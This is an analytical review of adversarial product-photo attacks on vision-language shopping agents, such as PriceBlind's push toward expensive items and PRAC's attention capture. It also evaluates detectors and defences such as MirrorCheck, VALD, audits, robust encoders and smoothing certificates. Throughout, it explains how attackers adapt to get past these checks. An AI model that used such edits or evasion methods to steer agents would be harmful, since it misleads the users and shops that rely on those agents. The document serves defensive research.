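Adding a second surrogate raised the success rate only a little on the agent whose weights the attacker has, but roughly tripled it on the commercial models. On GPT-4o, a third and a fourth surrogate added only 2 points each.

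When Qian and Kang tested the losses separately on Mobile-Agent-v2, the action loss reached 45% and the loss that pulls toward cheap goods reached 39%. The 39% result is some of the most direct evidence that concept injection can change a generative agent's choice, because the cheap-goods loss does not refer to a click. But the evidence is limited because the attacker had the agent's encoder and the user had asked for cheap goods. An edit toward "best choice" would not have a matching request like this.

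One of their comparisons is hard to reconcile with this result. Two standard search methods, MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM, reached 65% and 69% on the same benchmark. PriceBlind's search combines these methods, yet it reached only 45% when it used the action loss alone. Qian and Kang don't say which objective they gave the standard methods, so it isn't clear how much of the 82% comes from the cheap-goods loss.

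They also varied the user's request. The agent chose the expensive item about 68% of the time when told to stay strictly under $50, 91% when asked for something budget-friendly, and 95% when asked for "the best deal ASAP". The higher numbers are hard to interpret without clean baselines for these requests, because an agent looking for the best deal may sometimes pick the expensive item without any attack.

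### How far the attention data support PriceBlind's mechanism

Qian and Kang propose that the altered picture draws attention away from the price, so the agent gives more weight to the item's appearance than to its cost. They call this Visual Dominance Hallucination. In Qwen-VL, they found that attention on visual tokens rose from 0.32 to 0.58 under attack, while attention fell from 0.28 to 0.11 on price text and from 0.40 to 0.31 on everything else.

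Attention weights sum to 1, so when the visual tokens gain weight, the other tokens must lose it. If the attack had only strengthened the visual tokens, the weights on the price text and the remaining tokens would have shrunk by the same factor, to about 0.17 and 0.25. The price text lost more than that, and the remaining tokens lost less. This result fits the proposed mechanism better than the rest of the data does, because the attack seems to have reduced attention to the price text in particular.

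The rest of the evidence is weaker. Qian and Kang's theory treats visual attention as dominant once it exceeds textual attention. But on unaltered pages, the visual tokens already got more attention than the price text (0.32 against 0.28), and the agent still chose the cheap item 96% of the time, so dominance in this sense is not enough to make the agent fail. The theory also holds the denominator of the attention formula fixed, which would leave attention to the price text unchanged, but it fell by 61% in the measurements. Qian and Kang offer the derivation as intuition for a simplified one-layer model, not as a precise account.

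A more basic problem is that any attack that gets an agent to click on an expensive coffee machine would probably increase the attention on that machine. To link the shift to the cheap-goods loss, Qian and Kang would have to compare it with the shift under the action loss alone and with attacks that failed, but they report neither comparison. They also don't explain how they separated price text from visual tokens, even though the price in a screenshot is part of the image.

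The agents' own explanations are mixed too. In 45% of the explanations for the successful attacks that Qian and Kang inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but called the item basic or good value. In another 30% it ignored the price, and in the remaining 25% it attached the neighbouring item's price to the item. In that last group, the agent was mistaken about the price rather than letting appearance outweigh it. Qian and Kang warn that such explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and that the attention data don't prove causation. They are right to be cautious, because the data are only compatible with the mechanism. PRAC provides better evidence about attention because it changes attention on purpose.

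### Steering a choice or disrupting it

With only two items on the page, an attack can succeed without steering the agent. If an edit left the model unable to compare the items, the model would pick the expensive one about half the time. Confusion alone can't explain the 82% on Mobile-Agent-v2, but it could explain the 41% on GPT-4o, which is roughly the rate expected if the edit confused the model on four pages out of five and did nothing on the fifth. Random noise had almost no effect on Mobile-Agent-v2, but this doesn't rule out confusion, because an adversarial edit can disrupt a model far more than noise does. A control that pulls the photo toward unrelated pictures, such as landscapes, would help to show whether the edit steers GPT-4o or only confuses it.

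The same ambiguity affects a comparison of two open models. *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tested shopping agents built on LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B in a self-contained online shop. Three attacks succeeded 52.6% to 66.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 but only 6.5% to 15.5% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, according to *VLM E-commerce Attack Surface*, a summary in Promptfoo's vulnerability database. In one example, the user asks for trousers and the shop shows an altered sweatshirt, a pair of trousers and a golf bag. The agent picks the golf bag and says it is a pair of trousers. The attack spoils the purchase, but the seller of the sweatshirt gains nothing. In another example, the agent buys the sweatshirt for $7,400.

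Qwen2.5-VL may resist the attacks in Paredes La Torre's tests without being robust in general. TokRA, which aligns every visual token with another picture, fooled Qwen2.5-VL about as often as it fooled Qwen3-VL. Promptfoo's recommendation to switch to a model like Qwen2.5-VL for protection therefore relies too heavily on results from one set of attacks.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on open models in November, using a page modelled on Seip and Hein's. The user asks for a certain product, and each of the five cards shows a photo, a number, a price and a rating, but no name. When the researchers blanked the photo of the requested product, Qwen3-VL 8B found it only 21% of the time, about the same as guessing. When they blanked a different photo, its accuracy was 93.5%. The agent was therefore identifying the product from its photo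 alone, and an attack could succeed by making a wrong product pass for the right one, which is closer to changing the agent's perception than its preferences.

One of Lin and colleagues' attacks, designed to survive compression and resizing, got the agent to pick the attacker's wrong product on 37 of 60 pages. After the researchers halved the photo's size, compressed it and enlarged it again, the attack still worked on 31. It could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, a quarter of the full range, so people can see the changes, although two annotators could still recognise the products. PRAC did better with an eighth of that limit, but Lin and colleagues ran at most 100 steps, compared with 3,000 for PRAC. Their attack also had to make the agent accept an unsuitable product, whereas PRAC only had to influence its choice between suitable ones.

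### Why the two attacks disagree about commercial models

PriceBlind appears to transfer to commercial models, but PRAC doesn't. For PRAC's transfer test, Seip and Hein computed one picture on Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together. It worked on all three, but was 5 to 24 points less effective than pictures made for each model separately. Averaged over all the agent instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the altered products 24.6% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the originals. GPT-5.4-nano chose them 18.3% of the time, compared with 21.8%. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so they look like chance.

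Much of the disagreement could come from how the two tests score an edit that confuses a model into picking at random. On PriceBlind's page with two items, such an edit would score 50%, far above the clean baseline of 2%. On PRAC's page with five suitable products, it would score 20%, the same as the clean baseline. The same effect on a commercial model could therefore look like a successful attack in PriceBlind's test and a failure in PRAC's.

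PriceBlind also computes each edit for the page where the agent will see it, whereas PRAC's edit has to work in any position, among distractors the attacker has never seen, and after several earlier steps. Edits weaken when they transfer to other models, and PRAC has already used some of its perturbation budget to handle this variety.

The two objectives probably also transfer differently. PriceBlind's cheap-goods loss acts on the image encoders, which are similar across many models. PRAC targets attention heads inside three particular language models, and a closed model has different heads that may play different roles. PriceBlind also randomly resizes and pads the page during the search, while PRAC's transfer test used several surrogates but no random resizing. When Qian and Kang tried PriceBlind on other encoders, its success rate fell from 82% with CLIP to 45% with SigLIP and 39% with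 InternViT, so its transfer also depends on how similar the encoders are.

Finally, the two papers tested models from different years. Qian and Kang used versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024. Seip and Hein used newer models but chose some of the smallest available, to match the size of their surrogates. Small size is unlikely to explain the resistance, since the smallest versions of Qwen3-VL were among the easiest to steer. Newer training may have helped the models resist, but no model appears in both papers, so the effect of age can't be separated from the other differences.

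The results therefore don't contradict each other. PriceBlind shows that an edit computed on open models could make large commercial models from 2024 break a price instruction on a simple page, either by steering them or by confusing them. PRAC shows that an attack that captures attention in open models doesn't carry over to two small commercial models. Running both attacks on the same models, with five products on the page, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the attacks themselves.

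Neither paper tested the large commercial models of late 2026. Zhao, Li and colleagues did test commercial models newer than PriceBlind's, including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, and report that their edits transferred better than those of the original M-Attack. They scored the models' descriptions of the images and did not test whether the edits changed the models' choices. Still, edits computed on open models can change how some closed models describe an image, so PRAC's failure on two small ones does not show that closed models are generally immune.

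## Detecting manipulated images

When an agent puts the altered T-shirt in the basket, it does what its user asked. Many safety monitors check a model's outputs for things that should never happen, such as a leaked password. They would not flag a suitable shirt at a normal price. An unbiased agent would have bought the same shirt one time in five, so even someone who knows about the attack can't tell from one purchase whether the photo caused it. A detector therefore has to examine the photo itself or a large number of choices. PriceBlind is an exception, because a simple program can compare the item's price with the user's limit.

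### Asking a model to find the edit

Another VLM is the obvious candidate for a detector. In the test mentioned earlier, Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that one of eight items was manipulated. How often the model found that item depended heavily on what the attacker had changed.

| What the attacker changed | GPT-4.1 picked the right item |
|---|---|
| Description, with subtle rewriting | 18.5% |
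| Image | 20.0% |
| Description and image | 26.0% |
| Name, with superlatives | 97.0% |
| Description, with superlatives | 98.0% |

Guessing would find 12.5% of the altered images. The percentages are all consistent with 200 trials per condition. If there were 200, GPT-4.1 found 40 of the altered images, while guessing would find about 25 and rarely as many as 40. So the model could detect some of the alterations, but it still missed four out of five.

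An image edit that misleads GPT-4.1's vision encoder makes the product look better to the model without showing that the image was altered. Superlatives, by contrast, are words that the model reads directly.

Jiang and colleagues call their test an upper bound on detection because the model was told that one item was manipulated. That bound holds for asking GPT-4.1, but a purpose-built detector can measure things that a VLM never reports, such as how far blurring a photo moves its embedding. They tested no such detector, so their conclusion that detection alone is insufficient goes beyond their evidence. Their test also requires the model to pick one item as manipulated on every page, so it can't measure the false alarm rate on pages without manipulated images.

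Wu and colleagues instructed an agent running on GPT-4o to stop as soon as it noticed an adversarial instruction or a conflict between image and text, but the attack succeeded as often as before.

### Comparing the photo with a description

If an edit makes a model caption a photo of a dog as a cat, the caption no longer matches the photo. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) looks for this mismatch by using an image generator to make a new picture from the model's caption. Several image encoders then compare the new picture with the photo, and the method flags the photo if the average similarity is low. Another version randomly picks the generator and encoders for each photo and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights.

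On sets of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked photos, the randomised version classified up to 99% correctly with BLIP-2, 85% with LLaVA and 67% with MiniGPT-4. Guessing would get 50%. Using CLIP to compare the photo directly with the caption reached only 51% to 62%. An edit computed on CLIP also brings the photo closer to the false caption, which probably explains much of this low accuracy.

Another option is to redraw the photo instead of the caption. A method called CIDER uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the photo, then compares how well the photo matches the text before and after. In the same comparison, it was right 77% to 87% of the time. This fits a finding by Akbarian and colleagues that one redraw per photo was enough to keep descriptions of altered photos far from the attacker's target.

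To pass MirrorCheck with a false caption, an attacker needs a photo that also resembles a picture of what the caption describes, in every encoder the shop might use. Fares and colleagues simulated this attack. Captioning has no usable gradient, so they trained a small network to approximate that step, and they averaged over the random choices. MirrorCheck still detected over 98% of the attacks when it used seven or more encoders. But they tested only ten pairs of images and targets and ran only 100 search steps, so the search may have been too weak.

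MirrorCheck detects changes in what the model perceives, so a seller can evade it more easily by changing only the model's preference. If the model still describes the shirt as a plain white T-shirt but is more likely to choose it, the generator draws a plain white T-shirt and the image passes the check. TRAP's pictures also actually show most of what the model describes, which would explain why MirrorCheck did so little against them.

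Wu and colleagues check whether each image matches the text the agent receives. Their agent relied on captions from a small open model. With access to that model's weights, an attacker got false content into 92% of the captions, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. In the check, GPT-4o captions each image on the page separately, and its caption replaces any text that conflicts with it. This cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero, but it requires a separate call to GPT-4o for every image, and 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

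To pass the consistency check, the attacker must also fool GPT-4o when it captions the image. The researchers' CLIP-based attack did this for 38% of captions, so they give 38% as the upper limit on its success rate. A stronger attack, such as M-Attack, could exceed that limit.

A shop could also give the photo to several models or encoders and look for disagreement, since an edit computed on one encoder usually affects that encoder most. Fares and colleagues tried comparing the answers of five VLMs, but this detection method was right only 57% to 70% of the time. An attacker can evade the check by computing the edit on many encoders at once, as most attacks on closed models already do. The check should therefore work better against edits made for one known model than against edits designed to transfer.

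### Cropping, blurring and compressing

Many adversarial patterns depend on precise pixel values, so a small change to the photo disrupts them. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, make ten copies of a photo, using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. They then compare each copy's embedding with the original's, and treat the photo as suspicious if

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\cos\big(f(x),\,f(T_k(x))\big)<\tau$$

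where *T*ₖ is the *k*th transformation. They set the threshold τ so that 5% of clean photos fail, which requires no examples of attacks. For the photos that fail, a VLM describes all eleven versions, and a second check measures how much the descriptions differ.

The two checks together caught at least 99% of altered photos on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and 91% to 99% on Qwen3-VL 4B. They raised false alarms on 4% to 7% of clean photos. Kadvil and colleagues also report a precision of 1, meaning that every alarm was correct, but they measured it on test sets that contained only altered photos, so a false alarm was impossible.

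An attacker can get past this defence by applying the same transformations during the search, so that the edit survives them. M-Attack already uses random crops. When Kadvil and colleagues relied on crops alone, LLaVA's descriptions of photos altered by M-Attack scored 0.359 for accuracy, compared with 0.360 with no defence and 0.722 for clean photos. With the full mixture of transformations, descriptions of the altered photos scored 0.673. The researchers didn't test an attack trained against the full mixture.

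This weakness is worse on marketplaces, because an edit must survive resizing and compression to work on a live shop. The edited image's embedding will therefore tend to stay stable when a detector compresses or blurs it. The method most easily catches fragile edits, which are the least likely to influence a real purchase.

### Unusual embeddings

A detector can also check whether a photo's embedding lies in the narrow region where CLIP and similar models place ordinary photos. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, argue that attacks tend to push a photo out of that region, which increases its expected distance from a randomly chosen clean photo. They test four measures, including the average distance to the nearest clean photos and the Mahalanobis distance,

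$$M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

where *z* is the photo's embedding, μ is the average embedding of clean photos and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. A shift of 0.1 counts as 5 in a direction where clean photos have a standard deviation of 0.02, but only as 1 where their standard deviation is 0.1.

A shop could flag any photo whose embedding is closer to the text "best choice" than those of real photos get. This should work best on edits with a text target, which move the photo's embedding across the modality gap between images and text. An attacker could respond by stopping the edit at a normal similarity or by using an image target, which leaves the embedding among those of real photos.

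In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure a photo's similarity to 70 general prompts about things such as animals, vehicles and food. They summarise the pattern of similarities, and its stability under weak transformations, in 43 numbers. A small network trained on clean and attacked images uses these numbers to score each photo. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

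The detector's ROC-AUC was 91% to 99.9% when it was trained and tested on the same type of attack, and 90% to 99.8% when it was trained only on PGD and tested on other attacks. In one setting, it caught 93% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. It takes about 30 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100, so a shop could check a million photos in a little over eight hours.

Those attackers ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker adds the detector's score to the objective and searches for an edit that moves the photo while keeping the score low. Both aims are subject to the same limit on pixel changes, so an edit that passes the detector probably moves the photo less. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran such attacks against their own method and the four geometric measures, on two sets of small images.

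| Detector | Average ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 | Average ROC-AUC on STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest clean neighbours | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.3% | 73.2% |
| Density of clean photos | 68.9% | 75.2% |
| Local dimensionality | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Response profile | 79.3% | 83.8% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, however, report that their measures hold up well against adaptive attacks. The difference may come from the models, the images or the strength of the attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also had a stake in their result, because they were testing competitors to their own method. Their attacks made a classifier name the wrong object in pictures of at most 96 by 96 pixels. An edit that makes a shirt more appealing might barely change the image's similarity to prompts about animals and food.

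### Pixel noise and traces of redrawing

Some edits leave signs in the pixel values. PGD changes many values by the full amount the budget allows, and product photos often have a pure white background, where every value is 255 and can only fall. If an edit lowers half of those values by 8, the background has a standard deviation of 4, while a clean cut-out has almost none. The shop could detect this with a simple calculation on the uploaded file, if it runs the check before compressing the photo. A seller can avoid detection by leaving the background unedited. If the background covers half the photo and its pixels matter as much as the rest, doing so loses about half of the effect in the linear estimate. The same pattern is much harder to detect on textured fabric.

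Redrawn pictures such as TRAP's have no added noise pattern, but image generators usually build a picture from a smaller internal version, and enlarging it can leave faint regular traces that a forensic classifier can learn to detect. An attacker can weaken the traces by resizing and compressing the picture, or can switch to a generator that the classifier has never seen. For a shop, the bigger problem is that honest sellers also use AI editors to replace dull backgrounds, so the classifier can show that someone used a generator but not that they wanted to mislead an agent.

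### Auditing many choices

An audit of an agent's choices looks for the effect of an edit, so it works in the same way for pixel patterns and redrawn pictures. The shop or the agent's developer runs the agent on many test pages, half with the seller's photo and half with a replacement, such as a new photo of the same product. The positions have to be shuffled in both halves. If the agent chooses the product at a rate *p*₀ with the replacement and *p*₁ with the seller's photo, the number of pages needed with each photo is roughly

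$$n\approx 11.1\times\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The factor 11.1 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2% chance of a false alarm. The formula gives very different numbers of pages when applied to the published selection rates.

| Attack and agent | Clean baseline | Altered photo | Pages with each photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, image only, GPT-4.1 | 11.8% | 18.8% | about 580 |
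| CPS, image only, Qwen2.5-VL | 6.5% | 25.3% | about 80 |
| PRAC, average of four open models | 20.7% | 83.7% | about 10 |

An attacker can pass the audit by accepting a smaller gain, since detecting a rise from 12% to 14% would take about 6,300 pages with each photo. The attacker could also target an agent that the shop doesn't test, or upload the altered photo only for short periods. The audit still limits how much the attacker can gain without a high risk of discovery.

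The hardest part of the audit is choosing a fair replacement photo. If the shop uses a blurred copy of the seller's photo, the agent may choose it less often because it looks worse. Blurring every photo on the page makes the comparison fairer, although blurring will still hurt some unmanipulated photos more than others. Even a well-run audit shows only that the photo attracts the agent, not that it was manipulated, because good lighting can have the same effect.

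Checking records of real purchases takes less work than running test pages, but the results are harder to interpret. A shop could look for products that one company's agents buy much more often than other agents or people do. But different models favour different products even when nobody has altered a photo, so such a gap justifies a controlled test but doesn't prove manipulation.

### Why most alarms would be false

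Suppose that 1 listing in 1,000 has a manipulated photo, and that a detector catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of honest listings. Among 100,000 listings, 100 are manipulated and 90 of them set off an alarm. So do 1,998 of the 99,900 honest listings. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{90}{90+1{,}998}\approx 4.3\%$$

or about one in 23. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

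The published tests don't show how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare, because attacked images make up half or more of their data. On Qwen3-VL, VALD detects 95.5% of M-Attack images and wrongly flags 7% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, only about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. Fares and colleagues set MirrorCheck's threshold where the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. A shop with few manipulated listings would need a much stricter threshold and would miss more attacks.

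A marketplace therefore shouldn't remove a listing because of one alarm, but it can use alarms to choose which listings to audit. Auditing all 100,000 listings with 580 pages for each photo would take 116 million pages, while auditing only the 2,088 flagged ones would take about 2.4 million. The marketplace could also run a second detector on the flagged listings before auditing them. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both detectors would flag 81 manipulated and about 40 honest listings, so two thirds of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two detectors that both rely on blurring would tend to flag the same honest photos, so the second should use a different signal.

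Several alarms from the same seller are also stronger evidence than one. If errors are independent, an honest seller with 20 listings would get three or more false alarms less than 1% of the time. Errors won't be independent if all 20 photos come from the same camera and studio, so the shop should ask for the original camera files before it accuses anyone. While it investigates, it can show agents a reprocessed copy of the photo, which does very little harm to an honest seller.

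## Defending the agent

A shop can show agents a reprocessed copy of a suspicious photo, and an agent's developer can reprocess every screenshot before the model sees it. Developers can also change the vision encoder, the agent's instructions or how it decides. Researchers have tested some of these defences against altered product photos, while others are only proposals.

### Compression, blur and noise

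An adversarial edit consists of many small changes that work only in combination. JPEG compression divides a photo into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding the finest patterns most coarsely, which removes much of a weak, fine-grained edit. Blur has a similar effect because it averages neighbouring pixels.

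Seip and Hein processed PRAC's pictures in several ways and measured how often agents in the mock shop still chose them. The agents were given the general instructions and reasoned before choosing.

| Photo and processing | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo, unprocessed | 19.5% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| PRAC, unprocessed | 93.3% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% |
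| PRAC, darkened by 15/255 | 89.3% | 78.0% | 97.5% | 73.4% |
| PRAC, random noise of 2/255 | 83.5% | 60.5% | 94.9% | 66.2% |
| PRAC, random noise of 8/255 | 20.6% | 24.4% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| PRAC, slight blur | 58.1% | 55.1% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| PRAC, stronger blur | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% |
| PRAC, JPEG at quality 90 | 26.3% | 24.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |
| PRAC, JPEG at quality 75 | 21.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% |

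At quality 75, a common setting for web photos, the average rate fell to 22.6%, close to the clean baseline of 20.8%. Darkening had almost no effect, because it shifts every pixel value by the same amount and leaves the pattern intact.

Seip and Hein doubt that such processing is a practical defence, partly because every method that works changes some pixel values by far more than the attacker's budget. This objection is weak, since a shop has no reason to stay within that budget and web users look at compressed photos all the time. Their more serious concern is that an agent has to read small text, and heavy compression or blur could make it misread a price. A shop can largely avoid this by compressing only its product photos, but a developer who processes whole screenshots can't separate photos from text so easily.

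An attacker can also prepare for compression, as in the attack on ImageBind. Seip and Hein ran PRAC's search through a smooth approximation of JPEG. After real compression at quality 75, agents chose the new pictures 53.3% of the time with Qwen3-VL, 45.1% with EvoCUA, 34.4% with Kimi-VL and 32.4% with GLM-4.6V. This recovers 44% of the loss from compression on Qwen3-VL but only 29% on average, though Seip and Hein call it a large part. Even when the attacker expects compression, it removes more than two thirds of the gain, but the seller still gets about twice the clean baseline. A longer search might do better.

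PriceBlind survives compression much more easily than PRAC. In tests by Qian and Kang, JPEG at quality 50 lowered its success on Mobile-Agent-v2 from 82% to 72%, and blur lowered it to 68%. The agent's accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 96% to 94% with JPEG and to 92% with blur. PriceBlind had a higher success rate than the other attacks at every compression setting they tried. It may withstand compression better than PRAC because its search includes random resizing and each edit only has to work on one known page. A defence that works against one attack may therefore do little against another.

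Random noise has an advantage over compression, because the attacker can't predict which noise the developer will add. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, so that the edit works against noise in general. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested noise as a defence on LLaVA-1.5 with its ordinary CLIP encoder. Noise raised the model's scores on attacked images from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, even when the attacker averaged over noisy copies. As the noise grew, the cosine similarity between the features of the altered and original images rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so the noise partly undid the attack's effect on the features. But Malik and colleagues concede that the defence fails against attackers who know the model fully and adapt to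 every part of it.

In diffusion purification, a generative model adds noise to an image and then removes it, ideally along with the adversarial edit. Seip and Hein rule this out for agents because it would delay every step and nobody has tested it on screenshots. The delay matters less to a marketplace, which could purify each photo once at upload. The bigger risk for a shop is that the model may redraw a logo or change a fabric pattern, so the photo misrepresents the product. Purification has not been tested against PRAC or PriceBlind. Removing fine-grained changes is unlikely to help against TRAP, whose redrawn pictures survived random noise.

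### Robust encoders

A developer can instead train the vision encoder so that small pixel changes barely move its embeddings. In adversarial training, each training step first searches for the most damaging edit within a budget and then adjusts the network to resist it. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, apply this to an existing CLIP encoder with a method called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings). Write φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for a frozen copy of the original. FARE solves

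$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

For each photo *x*ᵢ, PGD looks for the altered version *z* whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding, and the training then pulls it back. (Qian and Kang test this method as "Robust-CLIP". Their references attach the name FARE to an unrelated method for fair representation learning.)

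An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify altered photos correctly among the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. This doesn't train the encoder on phrases outside those categories. It also controls only the direction of each embedding, while VLMs use its length as well. FARE keeps both the direction and the length close to the original, so a developer can swap the new encoder into a finished VLM without retraining the rest. FARE needs no labels, and its training takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

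When LLaVA-1.5 used ordinary CLIP, an attack with a budget of 4/255 cut its caption score on everyday photos from 115.5 to 3.1. (The score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.) With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the score was 102.4 on clean photos and 40.9 under attack. In a separate test, attackers used 10,000 search steps per photo to try to make LLaVA output one of six exact sentences. They succeeded on all 150 attempts with ordinary CLIP and on none with FARE.

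The loss of accuracy is largest for reading text. On questions about words in images, FARE lowered LLaVA's accuracy on clean photos from 37.1% to 27.6%. An agent needs this ability to read prices and product names from a screenshot.

FARE also weakens at 8/255, the budget that PRAC and PriceBlind use. Malik and colleagues found that attackers at this budget could again make LLaVA write a chosen caption most of the time. They argue that FARE is convenient because its encoder stays close to CLIP's original embeddings, but that this also keeps the encoder from becoming much more robust. They therefore trained LLaVA around an encoder from a different project, AdvXL, whose developers had trained it on adversarial images from the start, using a large collection of web images and captions. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions, with a strong series of attacks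 at 8/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL, large version | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXL, with adversarial training of the language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The AdvXL encoder does better than FARE on both clean and attacked images, so part of FARE's loss in accuracy comes from how it is trained rather than from robustness itself. AdvXL also preserves more of the model's ability to read, scoring 39.0% on clean text questions, compared with 31.0% for FARE and 42.9% for ordinary CLIP. But the model with AdvXL still loses about half its accuracy under attack.

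Adversarial training of the language model helps only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and strong attacks still reduced it to zero.

Other successors have improved on FARE by less. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports gains of 1.8 points in the caption score and 1.4 percentage points on questions at 8/255. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses CLIP's original training objective on adversarial web images and their captions. Averaged over 14 datasets, its encoder correctly classified 56% of clean images and 34% to 35% of attacked ones, at a budget of only 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses better text descriptions to guide training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's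 text encoder needs robust training too, which matters for a search engine that compares queries with photos but not for a VLM that uses only the image encoder.

Robust encoders only partly protected agents against PriceBlind. On Mobile-Agent-v2, FARE cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 58%, and AdPO, a later method, cut it to 53%. Clean accuracy was 93% with FARE and 95% with AdPO. Qian and Kang suggest that PriceBlind still works because it moves a photo toward other real photos, while robust training guards against large, arbitrary shifts. But FARE's objective penalises every shift within its budget, whatever the direction. A simpler explanation is that PriceBlind uses perturbations of 8/255, while FARE's developers trained it on perturbations of at most 4/255. Malik and colleagues also saw FARE fail at 8/255.

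Robust encoders may protect better against a seller who doesn't know about them. Schlarmann and colleagues altered photos using another VLM with ordinary CLIP, then tested them on LLaVA. Its caption score fell to 25.5 with its own CLIP encoder but stayed at 108.8 with the robust encoder FARE. A seller could respond by adding robust encoders to the surrogates, since the weights of several are public.

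Seip and Hein recommend adversarial training for open models, but they didn't test a robust encoder against PRAC. PRAC targets attention inside the language model, but its edit to the image still has to pass through the encoder, so a robust encoder should weaken the attack. It's unknown by how much, and the encoders above were trained on ordinary photos rather than screenshots.

### What a certificate can guarantee

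All these defences could fail against a better attack. A certified defence, by contrast, comes with a mathematical proof that no edit below a certain size can change the result by more than a stated amount. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A small edit hardly changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the most common answer if that answer has a clear majority.

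Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, extend this from answers to embeddings. Their smoothed encoder returns the average embedding *f̂* of many copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ. They define a robustness score *S* from the average cosine similarity between the noisy and clean embeddings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If an edit has size *r*, then

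$$\cos\big(\hat f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The guarantee applies as long as Φ⁻¹(*S*) is greater than *r*/σ.

The size *r* is the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. A seller's budget limits each change separately, and this is where the guarantee becomes weak. If a seller changes all 150,528 values of a photo of 224 by 224 pixels by 8/255, the edit has an ℓ₂ norm of

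$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2$$

Suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the noisy embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 to the clean one, which gives *S* = 0.95. The guaranteed similarity is then 0.79 for an edit of size 0.1, about 0.5 for one of size 0.24, and zero at 0.41. An edit that changes every pixel value by only 1/255 already has a size of 1.5. To guarantee a similarity above zero for an edit of size 12.2 with the same *S*, σ would have to exceed 7.4, more than seven times the range from black to white.

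Even the achievable guarantees are weak. Xia and colleagues use a similarity threshold of 0.5, but two arbitrary photos have an average similarity of 0.47 in CLIP. They add one network that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the embedding afterwards, and they also report better results against real attacks. Both networks raise *S*, but they can't close a gap this large.

A different kind of noise won't solve the problem either. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that protects every possible classifier against a per-pixel budget must grow with the size of the image until it hides the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that Gaussian noise is already about as good as any in this respect. Xia, Yu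 and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* to split the image into two smaller ones and smooth them separately. With equal halves, this raises the upper limit on the size of change that can be certified by a factor of about 2.8, but the example above needs a factor of 30. These proofs don't rule out certificates based on methods other than smoothing.

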